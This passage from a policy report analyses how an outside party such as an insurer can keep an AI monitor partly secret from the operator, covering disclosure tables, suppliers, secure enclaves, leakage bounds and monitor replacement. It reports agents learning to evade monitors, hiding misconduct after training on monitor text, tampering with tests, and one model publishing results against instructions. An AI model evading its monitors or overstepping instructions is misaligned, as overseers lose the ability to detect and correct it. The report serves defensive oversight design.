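| Threshold | Judge how much suspicion an agent can raise without a flag, if it also has scores | To plan how many flags its staff will have to review | Little, if the outside principal reviews the flags |
| Verdict on each run | Reward or discard runs accordingly | To stop harm, repair faults and contest mistakes | Misconduct that somebody has already found may continue |
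| Categories of misconduct | Attend to those and neglect the rest | To know the rules | The operator may break rules it would have followed, or avoid useful work |
| Monthly totals | Choose between versions of the agent | To learn whether its own monitor is missing something | Managers lose an outside check on their own figures |
| Supplier's identity | Guess which base model the monitor uses, or put commercial pressure on the supplier | To check the supplier's security and conflicts of interest | A supplier with a conflict may go unnoticed |
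| Existence | Move risky work to systems the monitor doesn't cover | To agree to the monitoring and tell customers who reads their data | The monitor deters nobody |

The monitor's weights are the most dangerous thing to share with the operator, but an honest operator usually doesn't need them because it can block bad actions with a different monitor. If the monitor runs on a public model, its prompt needs the same protection, because anyone with the prompt can rebuild nearly the whole monitor. Knowing the monitor's threshold is of little use to an operator that never sees the scores.

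There is more reason to disclose the categories of misconduct than to withhold them. A firm can't obey rules that nobody has told it, and telling it that leaking client data counts as misconduct doesn't make its agent much harder to catch. The main danger is that the firm neglects whatever isn't on the list. The insurer can reduce this danger by publishing broad categories and stating that the monitor also checks for other serious harm.

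Verdicts are the hardest item to decide on, because they identify particular runs, which is useful to honest and dishonest operators alike. Suppose the insurer sends the firm only the ten most serious violations each month, with the evidence from each run but no scores. The firm can stop the harm and repair the fault. Ten cases are far too few for reinforcement learning, which needed 384,000 scores in the earlier combined example. But they could still influence the firm's repairs and its choices between versions, and even occasional verdicts reveal something about the monitor.

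Hiding the monitor's existence is rarely practical for long. Somebody at the firm has to supply the agent's records, and privacy law may require the firm to know who reads its customers' data.

### Whom to keep it from

The insurer could withhold an item from the whole company, withhold it from the people who shape the agent, or only keep it out of the text the agent learns from. Each choice protects against something different.

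Withholding information from the whole company gives the most protection and needs the least trust, since the insurer doesn't have to know what happens inside the company. But it keeps that information from lawyers and compliance staff who have good reasons to ask questions and no part in training the agent.

Withholding the item only from the people who shape the agent lets the compliance staff do their jobs. The excluded group has to include everyone who writes the agent's instructions, repairs its training tasks, filters its data or chooses between versions. At the bank from the first section, which may never train a model, the people who write the instructions matter most. The weakness is that an outsider can't see whether the compliance staff keep the information to themselves, and the same managers usually oversee both groups. In a firm where three engineers do everything, the two groups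 are the same people, so the insurer has to withhold the item from the whole company.

The agent's training data needs its own protection because details about a monitor that leak into it can teach the agent to evade that monitor without anyone deciding to. In work by Haskins and colleagues, training models on text about their monitor was enough to teach them to hide misconduct. An operator can tell all its staff about a monitor and still keep the details out of the text it trains on. It can't hide from the agent the general fact that companies monitor agents, because public writing mentions it so often.

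The following division is a starting point for a monitor meant for measurement, and it assumes a firm large enough to separate its staff.

| Item | Compliance and legal staff | People who shape the agent | Text the agent learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | No | No |
| Prompt | Supervised inspection | No | No |
| Threshold | Yes | No | No |
| Verdicts | Confirmed violations, with evidence | A description of the fault to repair | No |
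| Categories | Yes | Yes | As rules of conduct, without mentioning the monitor |
| Monthly totals | Yes | Only after they have chosen a version | No |
| Supplier's identity | Yes | No, where practical | No |
| Existence | Yes | Yes | No details |

The people who repair the agent get a description of the fault because they need to know what went wrong. They can usually work from that description without knowing what led the monitor to flag the agent.

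### What secrecy protects

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) publishes the rules it enforces but has long kept part of its monitoring secret. It scores tax returns with a secret formula, known as the discriminant function, and uses the scores to help choose which returns to audit. Federal law lets the agency keep its selection standards confidential if disclosing them would seriously impair enforcement. If taxpayers knew that a certain deduction raised the score only when it exceeded 8% of income (an invented figure), dishonest ones could claim 7.9%.

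Besides relying on secrecy, the agency audits a random sample of returns, whatever their scores, and uses the results to update the formula. Without those audits, it could learn little about the cheating its formula misses, just as the coding firm learns nothing about the runs its monitor passed unless somebody checks them.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016) gave this kind of problem a mathematical form in *Strategic Classification*. A decision-maker publishes a rule, and each person it applies to then decides whether to change how they appear. A person with features *x* will change them to *x′* if

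benefit of a better decision > *c*(*x*, *x′*)

where *c* is the cost of the change. A decision-maker that knows the costs can allow for the changes in advance.

Suppose that only borrowers with a true credit score of 600 or more repay their loans. Any applicant can raise their score by up to 50 points without becoming a better borrower, and raising it further costs more than the loan is worth. If the lender publishes a threshold of 600, people with true scores from 550 to 599 will raise their scores and get loans they won't repay. If it publishes a threshold of 650, only people with true scores of at least 600 will reach it, and every decision is correct. The drawback is that good borrowers with true scores from 600 to 649 have to raise their scores too.

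The lender can publish its rule safely only because gaming it takes money or effort, which stops bad borrowers before it stops good ones. An operator with its own copy of a monitor may have no such limit, since each practice run takes only a little computing. Strategic classification therefore supports secrecy most strongly when gaming is easy.

Banks have a motive to game their regulators' models too. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) examines mathematically how much a regulator should reveal. In its analysis, disclosing the model leads banks to game it. The paper is often relevant to the case for secrecy, but it is at least as useful for showing the limits of that case.

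### What secrecy costs

Leitner and Williams argue that a bank facing a secret test may avoid investments that would benefit society, for fear of failing. Their 2017 working paper had already used this argument to challenge the conventional view that regulators should keep their models secret.

The coding firm could face the same problem. Suppose it wants its agent to correct faulty tests, which is useful but looks like the test tampering that OpenAI's agent learned. The firm expects to earn $50,000 from this work, but would lose insurance worth $200,000 if the monitor treated it as misconduct. It will go ahead only if it thinks the chance of losing the insurance is below 25%.

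A regulator can encourage the good investments by making the test easier to pass. Leitner and Williams find that some disclosure may still be best, for example when banks are very willing to take risks or when a shortage of capital does little damage. An earlier version of their paper found that secrecy is a mistake if the regulator can set the passing standard but is uncertain enough about the banks. An insurer with many kinds of client faces a similar problem, because a monitor lenient enough for one client may be too lenient for another. In the example, the insurer can do better than leniency by stating in writing that authorised corrections to tests are acceptable, which removes the firm's fear without revealing how the monitor detects tampering.

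The condition about damage suggests that how much to disclose about a monitor should depend on what it guards against. An insurer could disclose much more about a monitor for sloppy code than about one for the theft of client data.

Secrecy can also produce wrong decisions about people who would have complied. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, point out that people try to learn a hidden rule and game it anyway. They define the "price of opacity" as the difference in error between a hidden and a published rule, when both allow for gaming:

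price of opacity = error when hidden − error when published

If the lender hides its threshold of 650, good borrowers may not realise that they need to raise their scores. Suppose that 20% of applicants have true scores from 600 to 649 and none of them tries to raise their score. The lender wrongly rejects them all, so the "price of opacity", the increase in the error rate from hiding the rule, is 20 percentage points. Ghalme and colleagues prove that this increase must be above zero under a certain condition, and recommend publishing the rule when that condition holds.

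The lender could instead use a secret threshold of 600, which would work perfectly until someone discovered it. After that, the lender would have to guess how many applicants knew. An outside principal with a secret monitor has the same difficulty, since it can't easily tell whether the operator knows nothing about the monitor or has worked out a good deal.

For AI monitors, the result is a good argument for publishing the requirements that an honest operator has to act on. If a monitor treats any unexplained change to a test as suspicious, the operator should know that its agent has to record its reasons for making one. The result has much less bearing on whether to publish the monitor's weights, which an honest operator doesn't need to comply.

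### Safeguards that survive being known

The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured the whole system. The only secret should be a key that its users could easily change. Engineers have since applied Kerckhoffs's principle to computer security, and it is the most familiar objection to protecting anything by hiding how it works.

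Today's monitors don't meet this standard. OpenAI's agent learned to evade a GPT-4o monitor through training that used only the monitor's verdicts. A monitor also has no real equivalent of a key, because its weights are the whole system and may take months to replace. The closest equivalents are the random choice of which runs to check and the tasks in a test, and an outside principal can change both quickly.

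The principle is still useful for testing a withheld monitor. The outside principal can assume that the monitor will leak, give a trusted team full access to it and measure how much recall the monitor keeps. Anthropic's harsher stress test worked somewhat like this, since the model rewriting the records could read the monitor's reasoning. A monitor that keeps most of its recall in such a test needs much less secrecy than one that loses most of it.

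Secret models also get less scrutiny from people with no stake in them. Kupiec's *A regulatory stress test to-do list* argues that confidentiality hinders independent checks of regulators' stress-test models, so little is known about how accurate they are. Monitors can have basic faults, like Zhou and Tao's probe that read the wrong point in the record. If an insurer ran such a probe in secret, the firm would be happy with its near-zero scores and no outside researcher could find the mistake. The insurer can recover some scrutiny by giving researchers confidential access or by publishing monitors after retiring them, although an old version may reveal a lot about its successor.

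The operator also needs a way to contest errors. If the coding firm's premium depended on flags, it could reasonably object to 1,990 false alarms a month. To do so, it would need the run, the rule the agent supposedly broke and a reviewer who could see both the evidence and the monitor, but the firm wouldn't need the weights.

Appeals are biased, because a firm will contest the 1,990 false alarms but never the 50 violations the monitor missed. If the insurer adjusts its monitor after each successful appeal, the monitor will tend to become more lenient. The reviewer can correct for this by examining some unflagged runs with every batch of appeals.

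### The Federal Reserve opens its models

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is now testing many of these arguments in practice. Every year it estimates how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. The results help determine each bank's required capital, which is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. A bank that needs less capital can lend or pay out more, so it gains from looking safe.

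Until 2018, the central bank published only a broad description of its models, according to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020). In 2019 it began to disclose some equations and important variables, and to show how the models treated hypothetical loan portfolios, but it still withheld part of the models.

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to disclose its stress-test models in full. *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) describes 21 component models, and the Federal Reserve promised to publish their equations, variables and coefficients where applicable. The public could comment every year on the hypothetical recession used in the tests and on any important change to the models. The Federal Reserve expected this to improve the models, make the process more accountable and help banks plan. ABA Banking Journal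 (2025) reports that Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, complained that the tests had never had a "meaningful appeals process" and said she was disappointed that it took a lawsuit to get the board to act. Another governor, Miran (2025), argued in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that the tests had not yet faced the rigorous examination that disclosure would bring.

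Michael Barr, the only governor to vote against the proposal, predicted in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) that banks would move into risky assets whose danger the published models underestimate. They could also temporarily adjust their balance sheets to look safer. He expected the models to become outdated because every change would require a lengthy review, and more lenient because banks would object only to the parts that raised their capital requirements.

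Barr also warned of a "model monoculture", in which banks focus on the central bank's models and neglect their own risk management. This is a serious concern for AI too. If a regulator published one good monitor, many operators would probably adopt it, and agents across the industry could end up misbehaving in ways it misses.

The size of the gaming problem is unknown. Barr criticised the central bank for acknowledging that gaming would increase without trying to estimate by how much. He calculated that three groups of revised models would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 tests, or roughly $115 billion. But that figure measures the effect of the model changes rather than gaming, and the proposal described other changes as largely offsetting them.

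The review process has already slowed the use of new results. In February 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) decided to leave banks' existing capital requirements in place until 2027 so that it could correct its models in response to public comments. Bowman saw this as a chance to fix deficiencies. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, saw it as the stagnation he had predicted, because requirements would no longer reflect banks' current risks. That month, banking associations asked for public comment on every model change, however small (ABA Banking Journal, *ABA, associations recommend revisions to Fed stress test proposal*, 2026).

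The Fed's board approved the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026, according to Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. Barr again voted against them. The rules are largely similar to the proposals, according to a Brazilian news report, TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. They set out the models for the 2027 test and, from 2028, average each bank's two latest results. The Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing the total. Two provisions of the final framework came from public comments, according to Campbell (2026), in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*.

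It will take several rounds of testing to learn whether Barr was right about gaming. Until then, the case shows only that a cautious regulator can decide openness is worth the risk, which may still be large.

### What an AI regulator could borrow

The central bank is keeping some protections against rehearsal. It proposed to take each bank's balance sheet as of 30 September instead of 31 December, so that banks' figures would be final before it published the imagined recession for comment. Banks with large trading businesses also face a separate market test, and the central bank proposed to choose its date from a period of a year instead of five months. A bank that wanted to tidy its positions for that test would have to keep them tidy for longer. Under the final rules, these banks face two imagined market shocks, and the larger loss counts.

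An outside principal could copy the order of events. The operator would submit a fixed version of its agent before learning which monitor would judge it. After the assessment, the principal could release the monitor so the operator could study and contest its mistakes. The principal would then need a new monitor for the next version, which would be expensive for agents that change every week.

New recession scenarios may protect an open stress test better than new tasks would protect an open monitor. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues found that an agent that has learned to hide on some tasks can also hide on unfamiliar ones. Gaming a stress test also costs more than gaming a monitor, because a bank has to buy or sell assets to change its result.

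### Four ways to divide the information

An outside principal can combine the separate decisions into four broad designs.

| Design | What the operator gains | What the outside principal risks | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything open | Full use of the monitor, and full scrutiny of its errors | The operator can train against the only monitor | The operator can't easily change the agent, or the principal can measure misconduct without the monitor |
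| Rules open, model secret | Knowledge of what counts as misconduct | The operator has little help in finding faults | The principal can afford one monitor, and honest operators mainly need clear rules |
| One accessible monitor and one withheld | A working monitor and clear rules | Evasion may carry over to the withheld monitor | The operator needs daily monitoring, and the two monitors use different evidence |
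| Everything secret | Almost nothing | The operator can't comply, appeal or repair | A short investigation into suspected deliberate evasion |

Being open with the operator suits a monitor whose evidence the agent can't easily alter, such as a server's own log of changed files. Openness is also safer when misconduct would mainly hurt the operator, because the operator then has its own reason to keep the monitor working. A deployer that can change only the agent's instructions has fewer ways to exploit an open monitor than a developer, but it can still rewrite the instructions and see which versions get flagged.

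The IRS uses the second design, publishing its rules but keeping its formula secret. This works for taxes partly because taxpayers can keep accurate accounts without knowing the formula. A company that runs agents a hundred thousand times a month has a harder time knowing what they did, so it will probably build or buy its own monitor. That turns the arrangement into the two-monitor design.

Under that design, the coding firm keeps an accessible monitor that reads every run, blocks dangerous actions and shows engineers what to repair. Whether the firm may also train the agent on that monitor's verdicts is a separate question. The insurer runs the withheld monitor, keeps the scores to itself and uses them to judge the agent. It publishes the categories of misconduct so that the firm knows what both monitors look for.

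The firm's earlier figures show the advantage of giving it access to a monitor. With that access, its teams repaired most of the visible faults and cut violations from 500 a month to 140. If everything were secret and the firm had no monitor of its own, it might still have 500 violations a month, although the insurer could put more trust in its measurement of the agent.

The withheld monitor doesn't have to read every run. After the firm trains its agent against the monitor it can access, the agent commits 400 violations in 100,000 runs. A random tenth of those runs would contain about 40 violations, and a withheld monitor with 75% recall would flag about 30 of them, give or take five or six by chance. That is precise enough to reveal a large change if somebody removes the false alarms. The insurer can therefore use a slower and more expensive model than the firm could use on every run.

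Two monitors can also provide a rough estimate of what both of them miss. Ecologists use the same method to count animals by catching them twice. If *A* is the number of real violations that the accessible monitor catches, *W* the number that the withheld monitor catches and *B* the number that both catch, then:

total violations ≈ *A* × *W* / *B*

Suppose both monitors read every run. The accessible one catches 120 violations and the withheld one catches 300, including 90 that both catch. The estimated total is 120 × 300 / 90 = 400, which is correct in this example because the monitors' misses are unrelated. If they tended to miss the same violations, and both caught 110, the estimate would fall to about 327. Real monitors tend to make the same mistakes, so the insurer should expect the true total to be higher than the estimate.

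The design loses most of its value if evasion learned against the monitors the operator can train on carries over almost completely to the withheld ones. Better secrecy wouldn't help, because the agent would no longer leave the evidence those monitors rely on. The money would be better spent on records that the agent can't edit, or on people who thoroughly investigate a random sample of runs.

For most operators that run agents at scale, published rules with two monitors are still the most sensible starting point. They let the firm repair its agent and leave the insurer with a check the firm hasn't trained its agent against. If the insurer is unsure whether to disclose an item, it should withhold it at first. It can disclose more later, but it can't "un-disclose" what it has published, as Barr said of the central bank's models.

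## Choosing who supplies the withheld monitor and keeping it from leaking

Few insurers could build a monitor that keeps up with a modern coding agent, so the coding firm's insurer will probably need an outside supplier for its withheld monitor. The supplier needs to read the firm's logs, which contain client data and trade secrets, but the firm must never get hold of the monitor. The firm still learns a little about the monitor from every result it sees.

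### What developers and evaluators run today

Developers mostly monitor their own agents. In 2026, OpenAI monitored its internal coding agents with GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most powerful models at the time. The monitor read each session in full, including the reasoning, and people reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes. Older OpenAI models read the same sessions as an extra check. All of these monitors belonged to OpenAI, the operator, so none would count as withheld from it.

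OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for very long tasks that misbehaved in ways the company's tests had not predicted. OpenAI paused internal access and built a monitor that follows the whole session instead of judging one action at a time. When it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. This is useful engineering, but OpenAI itself trained the agent, built the monitor, chose the cases and graded the misses.

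Outsiders have begun to check such systems. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), developers' monitors caught many real cases of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. A METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic got past its monitors with modest effort. METR thinks current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes.

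Companies can also buy a monitor from an evaluator. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* describes a product that checks a coding agent's actions before they happen. Fixed rules settle 55% of actions, and a cheap model passes about 6% of all actions to a stronger one, which makes the final decision. In Apollo's own tests, the product caught 92.9% of high-severity failures, blocked no harmless actions and added 3–5% to the cost of running the agent. Apollo made those tests by inserting failures into records of real sessions, so the catch rate may differ for misconduct that agents come up with themselves.

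Watcher, as Apollo Research sells it, isn't a withheld monitor, because the customer chooses the models, thresholds and rules. The *Watcher* documentation also explains how customers can host the system and write their own graders, so an insurer could buy the product and keep its own settings secret. But the coding firm could still use the free version to practise against the standard settings, so the insurer would have to change much more than the threshold.

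### Six possible suppliers

| Supplier | Independence from the operator | Capability relative to the agent | Access to reasoning text | Cost | Conflicts of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate team at the operator | Weak | High at a developer, lower at a small deployer | As much as the operator has | Low | Shares the operator's managers and profits |
| Another AI developer | Strong, unless the two companies do business | High | The operator will probably refuse | High | Gains from a rival's failure, or fears a harsh review in return |
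| Non-profit evaluator | Fairly strong | Depends on models that developers lend or sell | By agreement | Donors may pay | Needs the operator's goodwill |
| Commercial evaluator | Depends on who pays | High, if it rents leading models | By contract | Fees | Wants renewals and other work |
| Regulator | Strong | Often short of specialists | By law, where it has the power | Taxes or levies | Political pressure |
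| Insurer or customer | Strong | Usually has to hire an expert | By contract | Part of the premium or price | An insurer wants to sell policies; a customer cares most about its own data |

A team inside the operator is the easiest supplier to set up, but outsiders will find it harder to trust than any other. Even if the staff are honest, their results can reach the agent by accident, much as OpenAI and Anthropic accidentally gave graders access to reasoning text.

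A rival developer has the technical skill to supply the monitor, but it would see the information the operator most wants to hide from it. The insurer can get much of the benefit by renting the rival's model and having someone else run the monitor. Watcher already combines models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Different companies' models still share many errors, so using a rival's model helps less than it might seem to.

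Non-profit evaluators have obtained unusually good access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning text, and had no right to approve the final report. But any of them could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the release of its information. METR admits that its need for good working relationships influenced its decisions, including how hard it resisted redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid enough nor relevant enough to its main assessment.

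According to its *Featured Research* page, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though it has accepted access and computing credits from developers. Because an evaluator can't work without access, it can depend on a company that doesn't pay it.

Apollo has a different conflict of interest. Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI* says that its product, Watcher, monitors trillions of tokens a month for business customers. Apollo also tests the leading developers' models, and Watcher runs on models from two of those developers. Apollo's blog lists its January 2026 announcement that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that can pursue a public purpose as well as profit, and its published rules on conflicts of interest. An insurer should read those rules and ask how much of a supplier's income comes from the operator or from the developer of its agent.

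A regulator can demand access that an evaluator has to negotiate, but may not have the staff to use that access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends private auditors partly so that safety doesn't rest entirely on governments' expertise, capacity and speed. Instead of supplying the monitor itself, the regulator could approve suppliers and repeat a sample of their work.

An insurer has reason to want high recall because it pays for some of the harm the monitor misses. But it might also ignore violations to keep a large client, or exaggerate them to raise a premium or refuse a claim. A customer has less to gain from exaggerating violations, but might pay for a monitor that checks only for leaks of the customer's own data.

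For the coding firm, the most practical choice is probably a commercial evaluator that the insurer hires and pays. Several insurers could go further and copy the Gujarat experiment by setting up a central fund that pays evaluators and assigns them at random, and by having the evaluators' work back-checked.

Whoever supplies the monitor may still not have access to the agent's reasoning text. A deployer that rents its agent's model may see only a summary of the reasoning, or none, so the supplier would need an agreement with the model's developer as well. Without one, the supplier will have to rely on the agent's actions and on records that the agent can't edit.

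### Reading the logs without exchanging secrets

The firm wants to keep its logs private and the supplier wants to keep its monitor private, but the monitor has to run on the logs somewhere. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem and argue that current practice neglects the evaluator's privacy. Evaluators commonly test a model through its developer's servers, where the developer could record every question, and a promise not to is hard to verify. For this reason, the makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning test gave OpenAI's o3 only a "semi-private" set of tasks and held back the fully private set.

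A monitor's prompt can leak in the same way. If the insurer's monitor uses a model from the same developer as the agent's model, and calls it through that developer's servers, the developer receives the prompt along with every log. The supplier can avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own machines, though that model may be less capable.

Secrecy also limits how much the operator can help the monitor's supplier. After one outside audit, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluator find more if it had known more about the evaluator's approach. The supplier can still get some of that help by asking the operator general questions about the agent without revealing how the monitor works.

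**Secure rooms.** The simplest solution is a locked room with a computer that has no outside connection. The firm brings its logs, the supplier brings its monitor, and a neutral person checks that only the agreed result leaves. Lawyers already inspect confidential source code under similar conditions. This arrangement offers no mathematical guarantee, because both sides have to trust the guards, the locks and the neutral person. It suits an occasional assessment better than continuous monitoring.

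**Confidential computing.** A secure enclave replaces some of those guards with hardware. It is a protected area of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the company that owns the computer can't read it. The chip also signs a hash of the software it is running. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file it was calculated from. Before sending anything, both sides can compare this hash with the hash of the software they agreed on, a check called attestation.

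In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) used an enclave to test Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private safety questions from MLCommons, an industry group that makes AI tests. They describe it as the first such evaluation to protect both a company's proprietary model and another organisation's closed test. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had used only GPT-2, a small public model, and five rows of data.

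Each side could hide parts of its code, as long as those parts called only approved functions that couldn't send data out. After the test, the enclave released summary results and shut down. The coding firm and its supplier could do the same with logs and a monitor, and release only a monthly total.

Running a model in an enclave adds little computing. Trask and colleagues put the overhead at under 5%, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts it at under 7% for a small Llama model and almost nothing for a large one. Microsoft already sells a service of this kind, and *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) concludes that running language models in enclaves is becoming feasible.

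But the protection fails if the cloud provider and the chipmaker collude, or if someone finds a flaw in the hardware or software. In the Gemini test, Google owned the model and ran the cloud, so the evaluators, who wanted to hide their questions from Google, still had to trust it not to collude with the chipmakers. The insurer should choose a cloud that belongs to neither side.

Attestation also can't show that the firm supplied all its logs, or that the logs are accurate. The insurer can compare the number of runs logged with the cloud provider's bills, which are harder for the firm to alter.

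Before an assessment, the supplier can commit to its monitor by publishing a hash of the monitor plus some random text, which stops anyone from checking guesses about the monitor against the hash. If the supplier later shows both to a judge or an approved reviewer, they can use the hash to confirm that it hasn't swapped the monitor. The firm can also publish hashes of its agent and of each day's logs to show that it hasn't changed them. Hashing is well established and takes little compute, but it proves only that a file hasn't changed, not that the supplier used the monitor or that the logs were complete to begin with.

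A zero-knowledge proof can go further and show that a result came from the committed model and a particular input without revealing the model, as *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains. But these proofs are slow to produce. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needs about 44 minutes to prove each token from a model with 7 billion weights. Even if each verdict were one token long, one such system would need more than eight years to prove all 100,000 of the coding firm's monthly verdicts, and about three days to prove a random 100 of them.

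*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a provable version of DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. *NanoZK* (2026) reports compact proofs, but measured them only on small components and projected the performance for a model the size of GPT-2. Neither result makes proofs practical for monitoring every run.

| Method | What it proves | What the parties still have to trust | Maturity in late 2026 |
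|---|---|---|---|
| Secure room | Nothing by itself | The people and the premises | Ready for occasional use |
| Secure enclave | The agreed software ran on genuine hardware | The chipmaker, the cloud provider and the completeness of the logs | On sale; early trials with both sides' secrets |
| Commitment | Nobody has changed the file since | That the file was right to begin with, and that someone used it | Ready |
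| Zero-knowledge proof | A committed model produced this result from this input | The input | Too slow for routine use |

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of governing AI systems in use and found that fifteen were based on commercial technology. That readiness assumes a cooperative deployer, but an outside principal needs the monitor most when the operator isn't cooperative. For now, an enclave on a neutral cloud, with daily commitments to the logs, is the best arrangement for regular monitoring. A secure room is enough for a yearly assessment.

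### How much each answer gives away

An enclave protects the monitor itself but not the information in its results. Information theory offers a way to limit that leakage. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A monitor's verdicts carry less than a bit each because most of them are the same. If the monitor flags a share *p* of runs, each verdict carries at most this much on average:

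−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The coding firm's monitor originally flagged 2.44% of runs. If the withheld monitor flags the same share, each verdict carries up to about 0.17 bits, and a month's verdicts carry up to about 16,500 bits.

| What the firm receives each month | Most it can learn, in bits |
|---|---:|
| A score from 1 to 10 for every run | 332,000 |
| A verdict on every run | 16,500 |
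| A verdict on a random 5% of runs | 830 |
| The ten most serious cases, unranked | 144 |
| One exact total | 17 |
| Pass or fail | 1 |

These are upper limits, because the firm could have guessed many of the verdicts. A few well-chosen verdicts could be more useful to it than thousands of others. The table also leaves out explanations, which can reveal far more than the verdicts they accompany. A sudden rise in the premium or an unexpected inspection also gives the firm information, even if the insurer sends no report.

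### Using the same monitor again

Statisticians face a similar problem with test sets, the data they set aside to check a finished model. If they change the model after each check and test it on the same data, they gradually fit it to the peculiarities of that data. The score improves, but the model may do no better on anything new. Dwork and colleagues studied this in 2015. One of their results limits the damage according to the number of bits, *b*, that the tester has released:

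chance of a misleading result ≤ 2ᵇ × chance without any feedback

This is because *b* bits of feedback can lead someone to at most 2ᵇ different choices. Suppose an agent the firm chose without feedback would have a one-in-a-million chance of fooling the withheld monitor. One exact total has 100,001 possible values, so learning it could raise that chance to as much as 10%. After two totals, the calculated limit exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing. Twelve monthly pass-or-fail answers could raise the chance to at most about 0.4%, and sixteen to about 6.6%.

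The formula is pessimistic, because a real firm would struggle to use every bit so efficiently. But the starting probability of one in a million is invented, and the insurer doesn't know the true one. If evasion carries over easily from the firm's own monitor, the true probability could be one in a hundred, and three pass-or-fail answers could raise it to 8%.

Dwork and colleagues also designed a way to make a test set last longer. The tester compares the researcher's result with the result on the hidden data. If the two differ by more than a certain amount, the tester gives the hidden result with random noise added. Otherwise, the tester only confirms the researcher's figure.

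The insurer could copy this by asking the firm to estimate its violations first. If the firm reports 390 and the insurer's estimate is 400, the insurer replies only that the figures are consistent. If the firm reports 120, the insurer says the figure is far too low. An honest firm with a good monitor of its own wouldn't need to learn about the withheld one, and would learn almost nothing about it.

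New runs each month don't stop the firm from fitting its agent to the monitor's blind spots, but the insurer can slow this down in several ways:

- **Query limits.** The insurer assesses only versions that the firm has already put to work. Otherwise the firm could submit ten and keep the one that scored best.
- **Delayed reports.** A quarterly result covers about thirteen versions of an agent that changes every week, so the firm can't easily tell which change helped. The delay is less useful if the agent rarely changes.
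- **Secret sampling.** If the monitor reads a random tenth of runs and the firm doesn't know which, the absence of a complaint about a particular run tells the firm little.
- **Replacement.** The insurer retires the monitor before the firm has learned too much about it.

### When harm can't wait for the report

A monthly total can't stop an agent that is leaking a client's data today, and it doesn't show which client to warn. Even a fast human response can be too late. OpenAI's long-running model published a coding result on a public website against its instructions. The company quickly withdrew the result, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. That leak did little harm, but a leaked password or medical record could do much more.

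The firm's own monitor therefore has to give immediate verdicts and be able to block actions. The withheld monitor should do so only in emergencies, when the insurer sees serious harm that the firm's monitor has missed. A warning that identifies one run among 100,000 reveals up to 17 bits, as much as an exact monthly total. The insurer should still send it, preferably to security staff who don't shape the agent, and then replace the monitor earlier than planned.

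### A schedule for replacement

With pass-or-fail answers once a month, replacing the monitor every year is a reasonable starting point. The insurer should replace it sooner if it has sent several emergency warnings, suspects a leak, or learns that the firm has moved its agent to a new underlying model. The supplier should change the monitor's underlying model or the evidence it reads, not just a few sentences of its prompt.

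The insurer also needs to run the old and new monitors on the same month of logs. Suppose the old one flags 300 real violations and the new one flags 360. Without this comparison, the insurer would think the agent's conduct had become 20% worse.

A successor monitor has to be ready before the insurer needs it, which is expensive for one insurer to fund alone. A supplier that serves many insurers can spread the cost among them, but then a leak at one affects them all. To limit the damage, the supplier could keep several monitors and assign them to insurers at random. Good monitors may also need much more investment than today's products receive. Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* mentions a research agenda that considers how to spend $10–100 million on building extremely good monitors for coding agents.

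### Monitors that fall behind and false alarms that nobody can contest

A monitor can become unreliable without a leak if the agent becomes more capable. Suppose a new version of the firm's agent still commits 400 violations a month, but they are subtle enough to reduce the withheld monitor's recall from 75% to 50%. The monitor now catches 200 violations instead of 300, and the insurer might reward the firm for a drop in violations that never happened. The supplier should measure recall again whenever the agent's underlying model changes, and its contract should require it to upgrade the monitor if recall has dropped too far.

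False alarms cause the opposite mistake, and the firm can't contest flags it never sees. If the withheld monitor reads every run, catches 300 of the 400 violations and wrongly flags 2% of proper runs, it will raise about 2,290 flags, only 13% of them for actual violations. Reviewing them all at $20 each would cost nearly $46,000 a month.

An independent reviewer could instead check a random 300 flags inside the secure room or the enclave, for $6,000. If about 39 of them are real, the insurer can estimate that the monitor caught roughly 300 violations in all, give or take about 80. The insurer would base its decision on that estimate, so the firm wouldn't pay for false alarms or find out which runs the monitor had flagged. If the insurer wants to cancel the policy, the firm should be able to ask a second reviewer to repeat the check on a fresh sample.

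## Testing whether an agent has been fitted to its monitor

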